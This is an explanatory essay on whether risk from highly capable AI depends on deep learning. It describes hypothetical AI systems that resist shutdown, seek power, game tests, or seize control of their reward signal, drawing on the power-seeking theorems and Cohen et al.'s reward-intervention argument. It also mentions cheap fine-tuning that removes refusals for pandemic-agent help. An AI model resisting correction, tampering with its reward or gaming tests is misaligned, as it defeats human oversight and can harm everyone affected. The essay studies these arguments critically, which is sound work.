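# Does the danger from highly capable AI depend on deep learning?

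## What the question asks and what deep learning is

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs by training them instead of writing them out. Engineers set up a neural network, a very large arithmetic formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure repeatedly changes those numbers until the formula's output scores well on some measure. Chatbots, image generators and the program that beat a world champion at Go were all made this way. Deep learning overtook other approaches to artificial intelligence (AI) after 2012, and the leading AI systems of 2026 are built with it.

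Some researchers fear that AI much more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, possibly including human extinction. Some of their arguments are about what any very capable machine could do, regardless of who built it or how. Others are about training, because a procedure that selects for good scores might produce a system with aims that nobody chose and nobody can detect. Both kinds of argument often appear in the same book, but they suggest different remedies. Changing the training method might remove the second danger, but the first would remain with any method that produced equally capable AI.

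### How training works

Suppose a courier firm wants to predict how many minutes a delivery will take. Its model multiplies the distance in kilometres by one adjustable number, multiplies the number of stops by another, and adds the results. These numbers, called weights or parameters, start at arbitrary values, say 3 and 1. For a delivery of 2 kilometres with 1 stop, the model predicts 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 minutes. The delivery took 10 minutes, so the prediction was off by 3, and squaring that gives an error of 9.

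Calculus gives the slope of the error for each weight, which is how fast the error changes as that weight alone increases. For a squared error, the slope is twice the difference between the prediction and the truth (here −3), times the input that the weight multiplies. The slope is −12 for the distance weight and −6 for the stop weight. Both are negative, so raising either weight lowers the error, and the distance weight has twice the effect. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction opposite its slope, by the size of the slope times a small step size. With a step size of 0.05, the distance weight rises to 3.6 and the stop weight to 1.3. The prediction is now 8.5 minutes, and the error has fallen from 9 to 2.25. A second step brings the prediction to 9.25 minutes.

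Nobody wrote the time per kilometre into the program. One delivery isn't enough to determine it, because 4 minutes per kilometre and 2 per stop would fit that delivery perfectly, and so would 5 and 0. The values that training reaches depend partly on the starting values and how training adjusts them. More data rules out some of the possible values, but doesn't always leave only one pair that fits.

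A neural network does the same thing on a much larger scale, with the output of one layer of arithmetic feeding into the next. *“Obvious” Insights Take Time*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), lists three basic operations: multiply, add, and replace the result with zero if it is negative. Without the last one, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single round of multiplying and adding. "Deep" means that there are many layers. Neural networks date from 1943, and researchers first applied gradient descent to networks of more than one layer in 1967, but they needed decades more to find the tricks that keep the numbers from exploding or the slopes from vanishing.

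A large language model (LLM) is a network of this sort that works on text. *A Full Description of an LLM*, from the same supplement, describes Llama 3.1 405B, whose 405 billion weights Meta released publicly. The weights began as random numbers. In pretraining, the network processed 15.6 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). At each point it assigned a probability to each of 128,256 possible next tokens, and gradient descent adjusted the weights to make the true next token more probable. Pretraining took about 38 septillion computations (38 followed by 24 zeros). The finished model represents the word "right" with 16,384 numbers, none of them chosen by an engineer.

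Pretraining yields a system that continues text. Companies train it further to turn it into an assistant, or an agent that carries out long tasks, and much of this later training is reinforcement learning. The model makes an attempt, a scorer (a person, another model or an automatic test) assigns a reward, and gradient descent makes high-scoring attempts more probable. For example, a model might try one repair on a faulty program in 80% of its attempts and another in 20%. If only the rarer repair passes the tests, training makes the model try it more often. In pretraining, the text contains the right answer, but here the reward depends only on the result of the scoring, so a repair that merely fools the tests gets the same reward as one that works. heise online, in *AI Safety Report 2026*, reports that recent gains in ability come increasingly from this later stage, so arguments about reward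 apply to more of today's training than they did a few years ago.

### The training program and what it produces

"AI" can refer to either the learning algorithm, which is the short program that does the training, or the learned model, which is the large collection of numbers that training produces. Karpathy's *microgpt* is a complete learning algorithm for a small language model in 200 lines of ordinary Python, including the network's layout, the slope calculations and the training loop. *Lessons From Microgpt* (mukhal, 2026) quotes the note at the top of the file: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." A reader can understand every line and still have no idea what a model trained this way on trillions of words will do.

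Yudkowsky and Soares use this distinction to explain why experts seem to contradict one another about whether anyone understands AI. *Why does gradient descent matter?* argues that engineers who insist the field understands its creations usually mean the training process, which people do know a great deal about. The book describes the products of that process as "grown, not crafted". In a review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) explains the phrase by noting that engineers can read the logic of traditional software line by line, but nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and tell what behaviour they encode. The book compares the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but hardly anything about how its DNA will shape its behaviour. The comparison is limited because engineers can pause training, test the half-finished product and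 change course, a point Kraus makes against the book's related analogy with natural selection.

Symbolic AI is the main historical alternative to deep learning. A symbolic system represents knowledge as explicit rules, facts and logical steps, usually written by people. A symbolic courier program might contain the rule "allow four minutes per kilometre and two per stop" and the fact that a certain bridge closes on Sundays. It would then deduce that Sunday's parcels need a longer route. If a parcel came late, a manager could find the rule that caused the delay and dispute it. People can read ordinary hand-written software, such as a payroll program, in the same way, though few would call it AI.

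The two-weight courier model is also fully readable because each weight has one simple function, even though the model was trained by gradient descent. Training alone therefore does not make a system opaque, and people disagree about what does.

### Language models are only one branch

Machine learning covers every method by which a program improves from data or experience, and many of these methods don't use neural networks. In an example from Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, a program starts with a random strategy for noughts and crosses, changes a few moves at random, keeps the change if the new strategy beats the old one, and repeats. Deep learning is machine learning that trains many-layered networks by gradient descent, and language models are one kind of deep learning system. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) lists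 other products of the deep learning boom, including systems that play Atari games, Go and Dota 2, and one that made progress on protein folding.

People often forget this when they argue about whether language models will lead to highly capable AI. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* traces current chatbots through multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind language models) in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. A successor that branched off in, say, 2017 would not be a language model, but it would still build on everything up to 2010. The best-known proposal of this kind is JEPA, a design favoured by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. As Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains, JEPA predicts a compressed, abstract summary of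 its data instead of the next word or pixel. JEPA systems are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, so expecting LeCun's approach to win is a reason to doubt arguments about next-word prediction, but not yet those about gradient descent.

### Warnings from before deep learning

Fear of machines that outdo their makers is much older than this technology. *In 1863, one man warned us about AI* (TechSpot) traces it to a letter by the novelist Samuel Butler. *AI Doomerism in 1879* (Gross, 2025) points to a chapter by George Eliot whose narrator imagines machines that repair, feed and reproduce themselves until natural selection "must drive men altogether out of the field".

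More definite arguments came in the twentieth century. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 Vernor Vinge added that the result might be human extinction. According to Burden et al., the arguments became more formal in the 2000s. Yudkowsky founded the institute that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Stephen Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as self-preservation and resources, a claim now known as instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom deliberately defined superintelligence without specifying how it would be built. In the typical scenario of those years, as *Foom & Doom 1* summarises it, a small team with little computing power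 built a program that improved itself from unimpressive to superhuman within weeks or months. Today's industry relies instead on enormous training runs.

None of these authors relied on facts about deep learning, but they did make assumptions about design, so their arguments may still depend on how the machine works inside. The formal work of the 2000s treated an advanced AI as an agent that acts to maximise expected value. Burden et al. observe that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave that way.

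### Three senses of "depends"

The claim that the danger depends on deep learning could mean three things. The first is that the danger would vanish if people built equally capable AI in some other way. The second is that the danger would remain but grow or shrink. In both cases the danger is method-dependent. The third is that the method makes no difference to the danger, and only our evidence comes from deep learning, because the systems people have been able to examine were built that way. In that case, the lack of evidence about other methods would not show that they are safe.

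Invented figures make the difference plain. Each row gives the chance of catastrophe once highly capable AI exists.

| Sense of "depends" | If deep learning produced it | If another method produced it |
|---|---|---|
| The danger would vanish | 0.6 | 0 |
| The danger would change in size | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Deep learning only supplies the evidence | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The figure for deep learning is 0.6 in every row, so looking at deep learning alone can't distinguish the rows. They differ only in the right-hand column, which is hard to fill in because no one has yet built a system by other means that matches the abilities of the best neural networks. Researchers have to rely on theorems, simpler non-neural systems, and reasoning about which steps of an argument involve the method.

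### The exchange between Barnett and Baker

Readers on the forum LessWrong argued over this in May 2025, in the comments under *AI Doomerism in 1879*. Matthew Barnett, who is sceptical of high estimates of AI risk, saw a tension between praising Eliot's foresight and claiming that present fears rest on a technical understanding of deep learning. He argued that if someone could have given the core reasons for these fears in the nineteenth century, the disagreement cannot depend on technical details, and it is a mistake to debate them as if it did. He applied this argument only to the claim that catastrophe is likely, and granted that it takes little evidence to believe catastrophe is possible.

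One commenter replied that Leonardo da Vinci believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, but that the Wright brothers' technical reasons were still real. A person can start with a broad uncertainty that Eliot might have shared and then revise it after learning what machine learning is like. Another commenter said that no technical fact about current systems had moved him more than the plain thought that building minds far smarter than ours is dangerous. He said that studying today's models to assess that danger was like studying beetle neurons to predict a government. Both commenters disagreed with Barnett, but the second conceded most of his point by making that comparison.

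Garrett Baker's reply was more exact. He separated the chance that capable AI arrives soon from the chance of catastrophe if it does:

P(catastrophe by a date) = P(capable AI by that date) × P(catastrophe, given capable AI by that date)

Deep learning, on his account, acted mainly on the first factor, simply because people extrapolated benchmark scores. In another example with invented numbers, the conditional chance stays at 0.4 while the chance of capable AI by some date rises from 0.1 to 0.7. The total then rises sevenfold, from 0.04 to 0.28, and the example assumes only that deep learning works. Newport, a critic of the whole movement, offers a similar history in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* He argues that after ChatGPT appeared, people who had long asked what would happen if superintelligence arrived began to ask what would happen when it did. Newport thinks this shift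 is unjustified, but it is also a change in the first factor.

Barnett answered that someone who always expected capable AI to come eventually has no reason to grow more worried merely because it is coming sooner. This seems right but incomplete. If the forecast has no deadline, and the chance that capable AI ever arrives is 0.95 both before and after the news about deep learning, the total stays at 0.38. Baker's explanation therefore works for forecasts with a deadline, but for a forecast without one it needs a further premise, such as that an early arrival leaves less time to prepare. Having less time would raise the conditional chance, but it would do so for any method that arrived equally fast.

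Barnett suspected that when people cite short timelines, they often mean that capable AI will arrive by a method they consider riskier than what slower work would have produced. That would change the conditional chance. If learning about deep learning raises it from 0.4 to 0.6, and the chance of arrival is 0.7, the total rises from 0.28 to 0.42. If learning about deep learning instead lowers the conditional chance to 0.2, the total falls to 0.14, and deep learning would count as good news about safety even while it brought capable AI closer. One participant in the thread said that language models had made him somewhat more optimistic and that reinforcement learning on long tasks had made him more worried.

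As evidence that timing was the main factor, Baker noted that a search of Arbital, a website with much of Yudkowsky's writing on the subject, gave two results for "deep learning" and five pages for "utility function". This is decent evidence of how the older arguments worked, but weak evidence of why anyone's estimate has risen since, which was what Barnett had asked. Barnett, though, never showed that a rise in the conditional chance must reflect something peculiar to deep learning. We would equally expect a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 if people had learned something from deep learning that is true of capable machines in general.

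### "Anything remotely like current techniques"

Barnett's main evidence was a sentence in Yudkowsky and Soares's announcement of their book. They write that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. Barnett took this to mean that deep learning was the primary source of their confidence. The sentence doesn't establish that, because it covers only a superintelligence built under those conditions and leaves open what would follow from other techniques.

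Elsewhere the two authors lean one way in one piece and another way in the next. *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?* says that they wrote to warn people about superintelligence, not language models in particular. They discuss language models because that approach currently works and because it shows how little anyone knows about the minds it produces. This is the evidence sense. But *Why does gradient descent matter?* traces their detailed picture of disaster to a simple optimiser stumbling on solutions that no engineer chose. That claim is about method, and it would presumably apply with less force to a method in which engineers did choose the solutions.

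Another participant in the LessWrong thread suggested how the two might fit together. On this reading, Yudkowsky and Soares think that a good outcome requires a detailed theory of how to put human values into a form a machine can optimise, and deep learning alarms them because it is on course to produce powerful AI without that theory. Intelligent aliens that evolved independently would be dangerous for much the same reason. If that is their view, replacing neural networks with another method would help only to the extent that the new method provided the missing understanding. The choice of method may greatly affect how difficult it is to give a superintelligence the right goals, but it has little effect on whether a hostile one could defeat humanity, which Kraus counts among the questions the book leaves unsettled.

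## Arguments that rest on capability rather than method

Two well-known arguments for expecting catastrophe from AI start from its capability. The first is that people would use a highly capable machine to do enormous damage, even if the machine had no goals of its own. The second is that the machine would have goals and would take control to achieve them. Neither argument has a premise about neural networks, but how the machine is built could affect whether some steps of the second argument hold.

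### Danger in human hands

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, bases his argument on how people might use artificial superintelligence (ASI), which he defines as systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. He assumes someone has built such a system and says it "doesn't matter" whether they used a language model or some other approach.

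Nielsen's main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks an ASI to design and help release a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Such people exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some scientifically trained, and its leaders ran programmes to develop chemical and biological weapons. Its attacks killed dozens of people. He worries that an ASI would supply the competence that most such groups have lacked.

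The example rests on a general claim that deep knowledge of nature can be used for both good and bad purposes. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. Future discoveries may include what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to use and capable of ending humanity. Bostrom calls the idea that such a recipe exists the Vulnerable World hypothesis. Nobody knows of one yet, but Nielsen's candidates include mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. An ASI that sped up science would find any such recipe sooner, and people would need less expertise to follow it.

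Nielsen argues that developers can't prevent misuse just by training their systems to refuse, because armies, open-source groups and others will want systems without such limits, and the limits are easy to remove. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made a publicly released model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen takes more seriously the reply that governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, control laboratory equipment and use AI for defence, much as they have contained earlier technologies. He thinks this works only if capabilities grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

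In a June 2025 postscript, Nielsen raises a historical objection to his own argument. Someone in 5000 BCE who heard that individuals would one day command 1,000 times as much destructive power would have predicted ruin, but law and democracy developed too. He considers it foolish to assume that governance will improve quickly enough this time. The disagreement depends on whether a recipe for ruin exists and how well people could defend against it. Facts about gradient descent would not settle these questions, which concern biology, physics and government.

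Nielsen applies the same reasoning to people who enhance their own intelligence with brain implants or genetic engineering, so on his account the danger doesn't require a machine. The method does affect how easily dangerous versions spread. Anyone who holds a network's weights can train it further, which is why Esvelt's demonstration was so cheap. But a readable symbolic program might be no better protected, since a user could find the rule that makes it refuse and delete it.

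A method that made AI easier to control wouldn't remove this danger, and Nielsen thinks it could make matters worse. He points to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. This technique made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass product, and the product's success helped start a race towards more capable systems.

### The argument from goals

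Omohundro in 2008, and Bostrom in work from 2012 onwards, argued that a machine's own goals could make it dangerous. The argument has four premises:

1. The system plans. It chooses actions according to how well they serve goals that reach into the future.
2. Most goals reward gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, so the system will try to do both.
3. The system's goals differ from ours, so it has no reason to stop where we would want it to.
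4. The system is able to prevail over people who try to stop it.

If all four premises hold, the system takes what it needs and people lose control of their future. Premise 2 rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some means serve very different goals. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists the usual candidates: self-preservation, better thinking, better technology, more resources, and keeping one's present goals. Keeping its present goals helps a system because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) recalls an extreme example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computing equipment because its only task was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

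How a system is built matters more for some of these premises than for others. A symbolic planner plans because a programmer wrote a search procedure for it, whereas a neural network plans only if training happens to produce something that works like planning. Deep learning could therefore be the safer method on premise 1. Either method could also produce a system that answers questions without pursuing any goal.

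Whether resources are useful depends on the world. A delivery robot needs electricity whether its controller is a neural network or a list of rules. But Premise 2 also includes the claim that the system will *try* to get what is useful, and this depends on how the system makes decisions.

The method probably matters most for premise 3. A programmer may write down the wrong goal, but other people can read it. Training may instead produce a goal that nobody wrote, which is a separate argument about how goals form. Among equally capable systems, the method doesn't affect the ability to prevail, except that people might notice a hostile plan sooner in a system they can read.

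### A theorem about staying on

In a 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues gave part of premise 2 a mathematical form. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to any given state. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal for a reward function if no other policy yields more reward. They then ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

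Suppose a machine can either allow a shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and bring about any one of three others. Its reward depends only on the final outcome, and the rewards for the four outcomes are independent random draws from one continuous distribution. Shutdown is optimal only if its reward is the largest of the four. Each draw has the same chance of being the largest, whatever the shape of the distribution, so shutdown is optimal with probability 1/4 and staying on with probability 3/4. If staying on could lead to 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be optimal with probability 99/100.

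The same count works without randomness. Four different numbers, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use "most" reward functions in this sense. For any reward function, they consider every way of rearranging its numbers among the states. If the environment has certain symmetries, at least as many rearrangements favour the option with more outcomes as favour the other.

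They also define power, roughly as the reward an optimal agent could expect from a state, averaged over many reward functions. If each outcome's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2 after shutdown, where the machine has no choice, and 3/4 where it can pick the best of three outcomes. An action counts as power-seeking if it leads to states with a higher average.

Optimal agents do not necessarily seek power in this sense, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which most do not. One road leads to two outcomes, and another leads to the same two and a third. The second road gives the agent more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But it is the better choice for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a longer way to the same outcome.

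The result also requires an agent that looks far ahead. Suppose that staying on leads first into a corridor, and A, B and C lie beyond it. An agent that cares only about the next state compares the corridor's reward with shutdown's reward. Each is equally likely to be larger, so the chance that the agent prefers staying on falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

Turner and colleagues apply their theorem to a position in Pac-Man where a ghost kills the player if it goes left, but the player can reach thousands of other states by going right. They consider every possible reward function instead of the game's usual score. For most of these functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids the ghost, even though few of them resemble the usual score.

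The numbers depend on how the modeller counts outcomes. If we distinguished three kinds of shutdown, such as those that leave the machine's work saved, lost or half finished, there would be three outcomes with shutdown and three without, and the probability would fall to 1/2. In a world as complex as ours, a machine that stays on can presumably bring about far more outcomes than one that doesn't, so the direction of the result seems more reliable than any particular figure.

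The proof does not depend on how the agent works out its policy. As long as the policy is optimal, the proof applies equally to a neural network, a symbolic planner and a table that lists an action for every state. However, it does not show that gaining power leads to catastrophe. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when an agent that gains power takes it away from others.

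### Systems that fall short of optimal

Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal, and that their theorems assume a finite world which the agent can fully observe. They expected their main conclusions to carry over, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that some of them do.

They replace optimality with a weaker property. A decision procedure takes a setting, such as a reward function, and returns a choice. It is retargetable from shutdown to staying on if there is a way of rearranging its settings that turns every setting which leads to shutdown into one which leads to staying on. In the case with four outcomes there are three such rearrangements:

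| Setting | Shutdown | A | B | C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 | Allow shutdown |
| Swap shutdown with A | 7 | 10 | 4 | 1 | Stay on |
| Swap shutdown with B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 1 | Stay on |
| Swap shutdown with C | 1 | 7 | 4 | 10 | Stay on |

Turner and Tadepalli prove that if every setting that leads to shutdown has *n* counterparts that lead to staying on, and no two settings share a counterpart, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to staying on as to shutdown. Here *n* is 3. The proof only counts settings, so it applies whether or not the procedure maximises anything.

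Many kinds of procedures qualify. One is a simple learning program that tries actions, records their rewards and settles on the action that seems best. Another has a dial with six positions, one of which leads to death. A third ignores its setting and picks an outcome at random. A procedure that always chooses death does not qualify, because no setting makes it choose anything else.

The random procedure shows how little the title's phrase "seek power" can mean. With our four outcomes, it stays on three times out of four, but it has no goals and would not resist being switched off. The fear of AI takeover is about systems that make an effort to reach the larger set of outcomes, but the theorem establishes only that most settings lead there.

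Turner and Tadepalli come closer to that fear with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player crosses deadly rooms and collects treasure. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning system, explores too poorly to leave the first room. No choice of rewards for the treasures would make it leave, so it is not retargetable in that respect. Suppose a better algorithm can reach a sword three rooms away, and a key lies in the first room. The trained agent may stay in the first room if the key is worth more, but it goes to get the sword if someone swaps the two rewards. Go-Explore, an algorithm that remembers promising places and returns to them, and good planning programs are probably even more retargetable. In this comparison, retargetability depends on how well the system explores, and DQN falls short even though it is a neural network.

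An algorithm is useful largely because people can point it at many tasks, so Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable. In 2022 they thought that training an agent was not yet dangerous, because the agents of the day could not learn the long action sequences needed to resist shutdown. They did not claim that these agents had safer incentives, so their explanation gives no reason to think that later, more capable agents will be safe.

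Turner and Tadepalli say their result does not cover systems that aren't retargetable, systems whose goals agree with ours, or systems where rearranging the settings changes only the immediate actions and not the final outcome. Their analysis covers planning and reinforcement learning, and they say only that it might extend to other kinds of network training.

The theorem fits symbolic planners better than neural networks. A symbolic planner takes its goal as an explicit input, and the theorem covers any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected value of outcomes. Applying it to a trained network requires a further assumption, that changing the training reward would change the network's final behaviour correspondingly. Turner and Tadepalli label the version of this assumption that involves internal goals as speculation. The most rigorous support for instrumental convergence therefore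 doesn't depend on deep learning.

### Goals that nobody draws from a hat

A theorem about most goals gives the probability of a bad goal only if all goals are equally likely, and developers don't choose goals at random. If 95% of the time they picked one of the six orders that favour shutdown, staying on would be optimal only 5% of the time, and the theorem would still be true. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count weights every rearrangement equally, whereas designers usually try to specify a good reward. They reply that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

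A better reply draws on what people want machines for. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a game-playing agent that gets its only reward for the starting position. It learns to stay put. If the reward moves to the end of the game, a capable agent has to survive until then. Customers mostly pay for work of the second kind, so commercial choice, though not random, may well favour goals that require a machine to keep running, at least until the job is finished. This is a reason to expect some resistance to interruption, but a weaker reason to expect a machine to seize resources without limit, because most jobs end.

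Designers also have some direct control over how a machine values shutdown, as *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows for an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. In its model, death ends the agent's experience and counts as a reward of 0 from then on. Suppose the agent expects ten more steps with an average reward of 0.6. Staying alive is then worth 6, so the agent prefers it to death. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward the agent can receive while alive, staying alive is worth −4 and the agent prefers to die. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1, and the best when they range from −1 to 0. The worked case above assumed that shutdown's reward came from the same distribution as the others. That assumption fails here because death's reward stays at 0 whatever range the designers choose for the other rewards.

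Two recent papers question how much instrumental convergence predicts. One of them, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), formalises the claim in decision theory and concludes that it contains an element of truth but may have limited predictive use, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something substantial about its goals. For example, a laboratory and a television station both confer power, but which confers more depends on what their owner wants. Tarsney finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That is plausible, since someone who controlled nearly everything would have both the laboratory and the station. If so, premise 2 becomes stronger as capability grows, regardless of method.

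*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes an inference in Bostrom's thesis. The thesis begins with the claim that certain means would raise the chance of achieving many different goals, which the paper calls Goal Realization, and ends with the claim that many agents will probably pursue those means, which it calls Goal Pursuit. The second claim can be false even if the first is true. For example, being prime minister would help most people achieve their aims, but few people run for the office because running is demanding and usually fails.

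The theorems partly avoid this objection for an optimal agent, because they count only cases in which staying on is the best choice once the agent has weighed all the rewards. They don't guarantee this for a real system. Showing that a real system would pursue what is useful to it requires knowing how it chooses, so the method of construction matters again.

### Agents that intervene in their own reward

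An argument from reinforcement learning avoids the difficulty about random goals. In this argument, the designers choose the reward carefully, and the problem comes from how an agent learns what the reward is for. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes.

Suppose a courier firm sends its planning agent a reward whenever customers are satisfied. The agent can hypothesize that reward depends on satisfied customers, or that it depends on the signal arriving at the agent's input, whatever caused that signal. Every past delivery fits both hypotheses, because the signal has always followed the satisfaction. The agent could test them by making the signal arrive without a satisfied customer. If it succeeds, it still gets the reward, and from then on it has a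 reason to control the signal and neglect the deliveries. Cohen and colleagues say that the agent can never separate the message from what it refers to.

The argument has six assumptions. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay about the paper, Cohen states the first, which is that a sufficiently advanced agent will be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about how its environment works. The agent must also see the value of testing the two hypotheses, and the test must have little downside. It must not start with a strong preference for the hypothesis that its designers intended. Taking control of the signal must be physically possible, and the agent must be able to defeat people who try to prevent it.

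A long-term planner would want to keep the signal coming, and people who can switch it off threaten that. So Cohen and colleagues write in an article for The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this sort would probably be "incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". In the essay, Cohen limits the claim to AI capable enough to take over the world, and does not expect merely human-level AI to pose such a risk except by helping to build its successors.

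Using figures he describes as deliberately optimistic, he puts the chance of surviving at no more than 61% if human-level AI arrives by 2070. Of those 61 points, 48 come from laws or other human action that stops dangerous systems. Only 10 come from the possibility that at least one of the six assumptions fails in every dangerous agent that careless developers build. These figures are one researcher's judgements and are not derived from the paper's mathematics.

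Cohen doesn't find it reassuring that real agents will fall short of his idealised one. An agent with no incentive to gain power might still gain it through a flaw in how it searches for good actions, though he expects such flaws to become rarer as agents improve. Imperfection can therefore prevent a harmful plan or cause one, and knowing that real systems aren't optimal isn't enough to determine which is more likely.

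The method of construction matters most clearly through inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The argument would fail for a method that strongly favoured the hypothesis about satisfied customers. No one has shown that gradient descent or symbolic learning programs have this bias.

### Whether a system wants its reward

The main objection to Cohen and colleagues is that reinforcement learning need not produce a system that wants reward. Turner made this argument in 2022, and he and Tadepalli repeat it in a footnote that qualifies their own results. Reward strengthens whatever led to a successful attempt, and the resulting system may care about winning, tidy rooms, or nothing in particular. It need not represent the reward signal at all, in which case it would have no reason to seize control of it.

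This objection also limits what the power-seeking theorems imply about trained networks. Turner and colleagues proved results about policies that are optimal for a reward function. If a trained network pursues something other than its training reward, counting reward functions is not a way to count the goals it could have.

Cohen replies that an agent must deliberately pursue reward to do well at a wide enough range of tasks. He grants that a chess program could collect reward just by trying to win. But an agent that faced one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 tries at each, wouldn't know what counts as success. It would have to form hypotheses about where the reward comes from, test them and act on the results. Cohen thinks an agent that had learned this strategy would consider it elsewhere too and find that it works.

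Cohen's critics answer that people manage new games by relying on prior ideas of success and adjusting them. Cohen thinks this is the same behaviour described in other words. The critics also point out that people learn partly from reward signals in the brain but don't devote their lives to maximising them. Cohen replies that people have innate instincts, so they are not shaped by reinforcement learning alone.

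Cohen treats the question as settled, but his example shows only that a versatile agent must be able to use reward as evidence about what a task requires. A person learning a new game also watches the score to work out the goal, and few people then tamper with the scoreboard. For Cohen's argument to succeed, the agent must value the reward signal itself, or at least value nothing else that would stop it from tampering with that signal. Whether training produces such an agent is an empirical question about particular methods. The critics haven't settled the question either, since their account allows that some trained systems will come to want reward.

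Cohen and colleagues discuss several designs that might avoid the problem. An agent could plan only over a short period, imitate people, avoid risks, choose at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best one, or infer human goals from human behaviour. They have concerns about all of these, though in his essay Cohen exempts short-sighted agents and close imitators of people from his general criticism of safety proposals. Pretraining a language model on human text is a kind of imitation, so the argument applies less to pretraining than to the reinforcement learning that follows. Both stages use neural networks and gradient descent, which suggests that the important difference is between imitating people and planning for reward.

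Work on agents that contain no neural network also suggests that the danger does not depend on deep learning. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal reward-seeking agent that no computer could run. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) review the reasons to think that AIXI would seek unlimited power in order to control its reward. They then design another agent from the same mathematics. It learns to collect at least as much reward as a human mentor while asking the mentor for help less and less often. Under one formal assumption, it eventually learns that nothing it does to the outside world affects its reward, so it has no incentive to interfere there. Neither agent involves gradient descent, but only the first has the dangerous incentive.

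## What reasoning about unlimited computing power shows

AIXI and the optimal agents in the power-seeking theorems are programs that nobody could run. Arguments about them bear on real AI only if some of what is true of them is also true of programs that can be run. Researchers use the term "unbounded analysis" for reasoning about what a program would do with more computing power than the physical universe could supply. Chess is the usual example, because researchers described a chess program that was impossible to run decades before anyone had a practical one.

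### A perfect chess program

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. As MIRI retells it, Poe argued that no calculating machine could play chess, because each step in such a machine follows necessarily from the one before, while chess moves do not. He was right that the Turk hid a human player, but wrong that no machine could play chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) explained how a computer could play perfectly.

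The program lists every legal move, every reply, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. The list is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program then works backwards from the final positions. Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black's replies lead to a White win or a White loss. After the second, they lead to a White win or a draw. Black will pick the reply that is worse for White, so White should play the second move, which leads to a draw. Repeating this back to the opening gives perfect play.

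No computer could search every line of play in chess. Hsu (2013), in *Shannon’s 1950 chess paper*, reproduces Shannon's estimate of how many there are. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities. A typical game has 40 such pairs of moves, which makes 1,000^40, or 10^120, lines of play. Shannon calculated that a computer checking one line per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his numbers actually give about 10^106 years.

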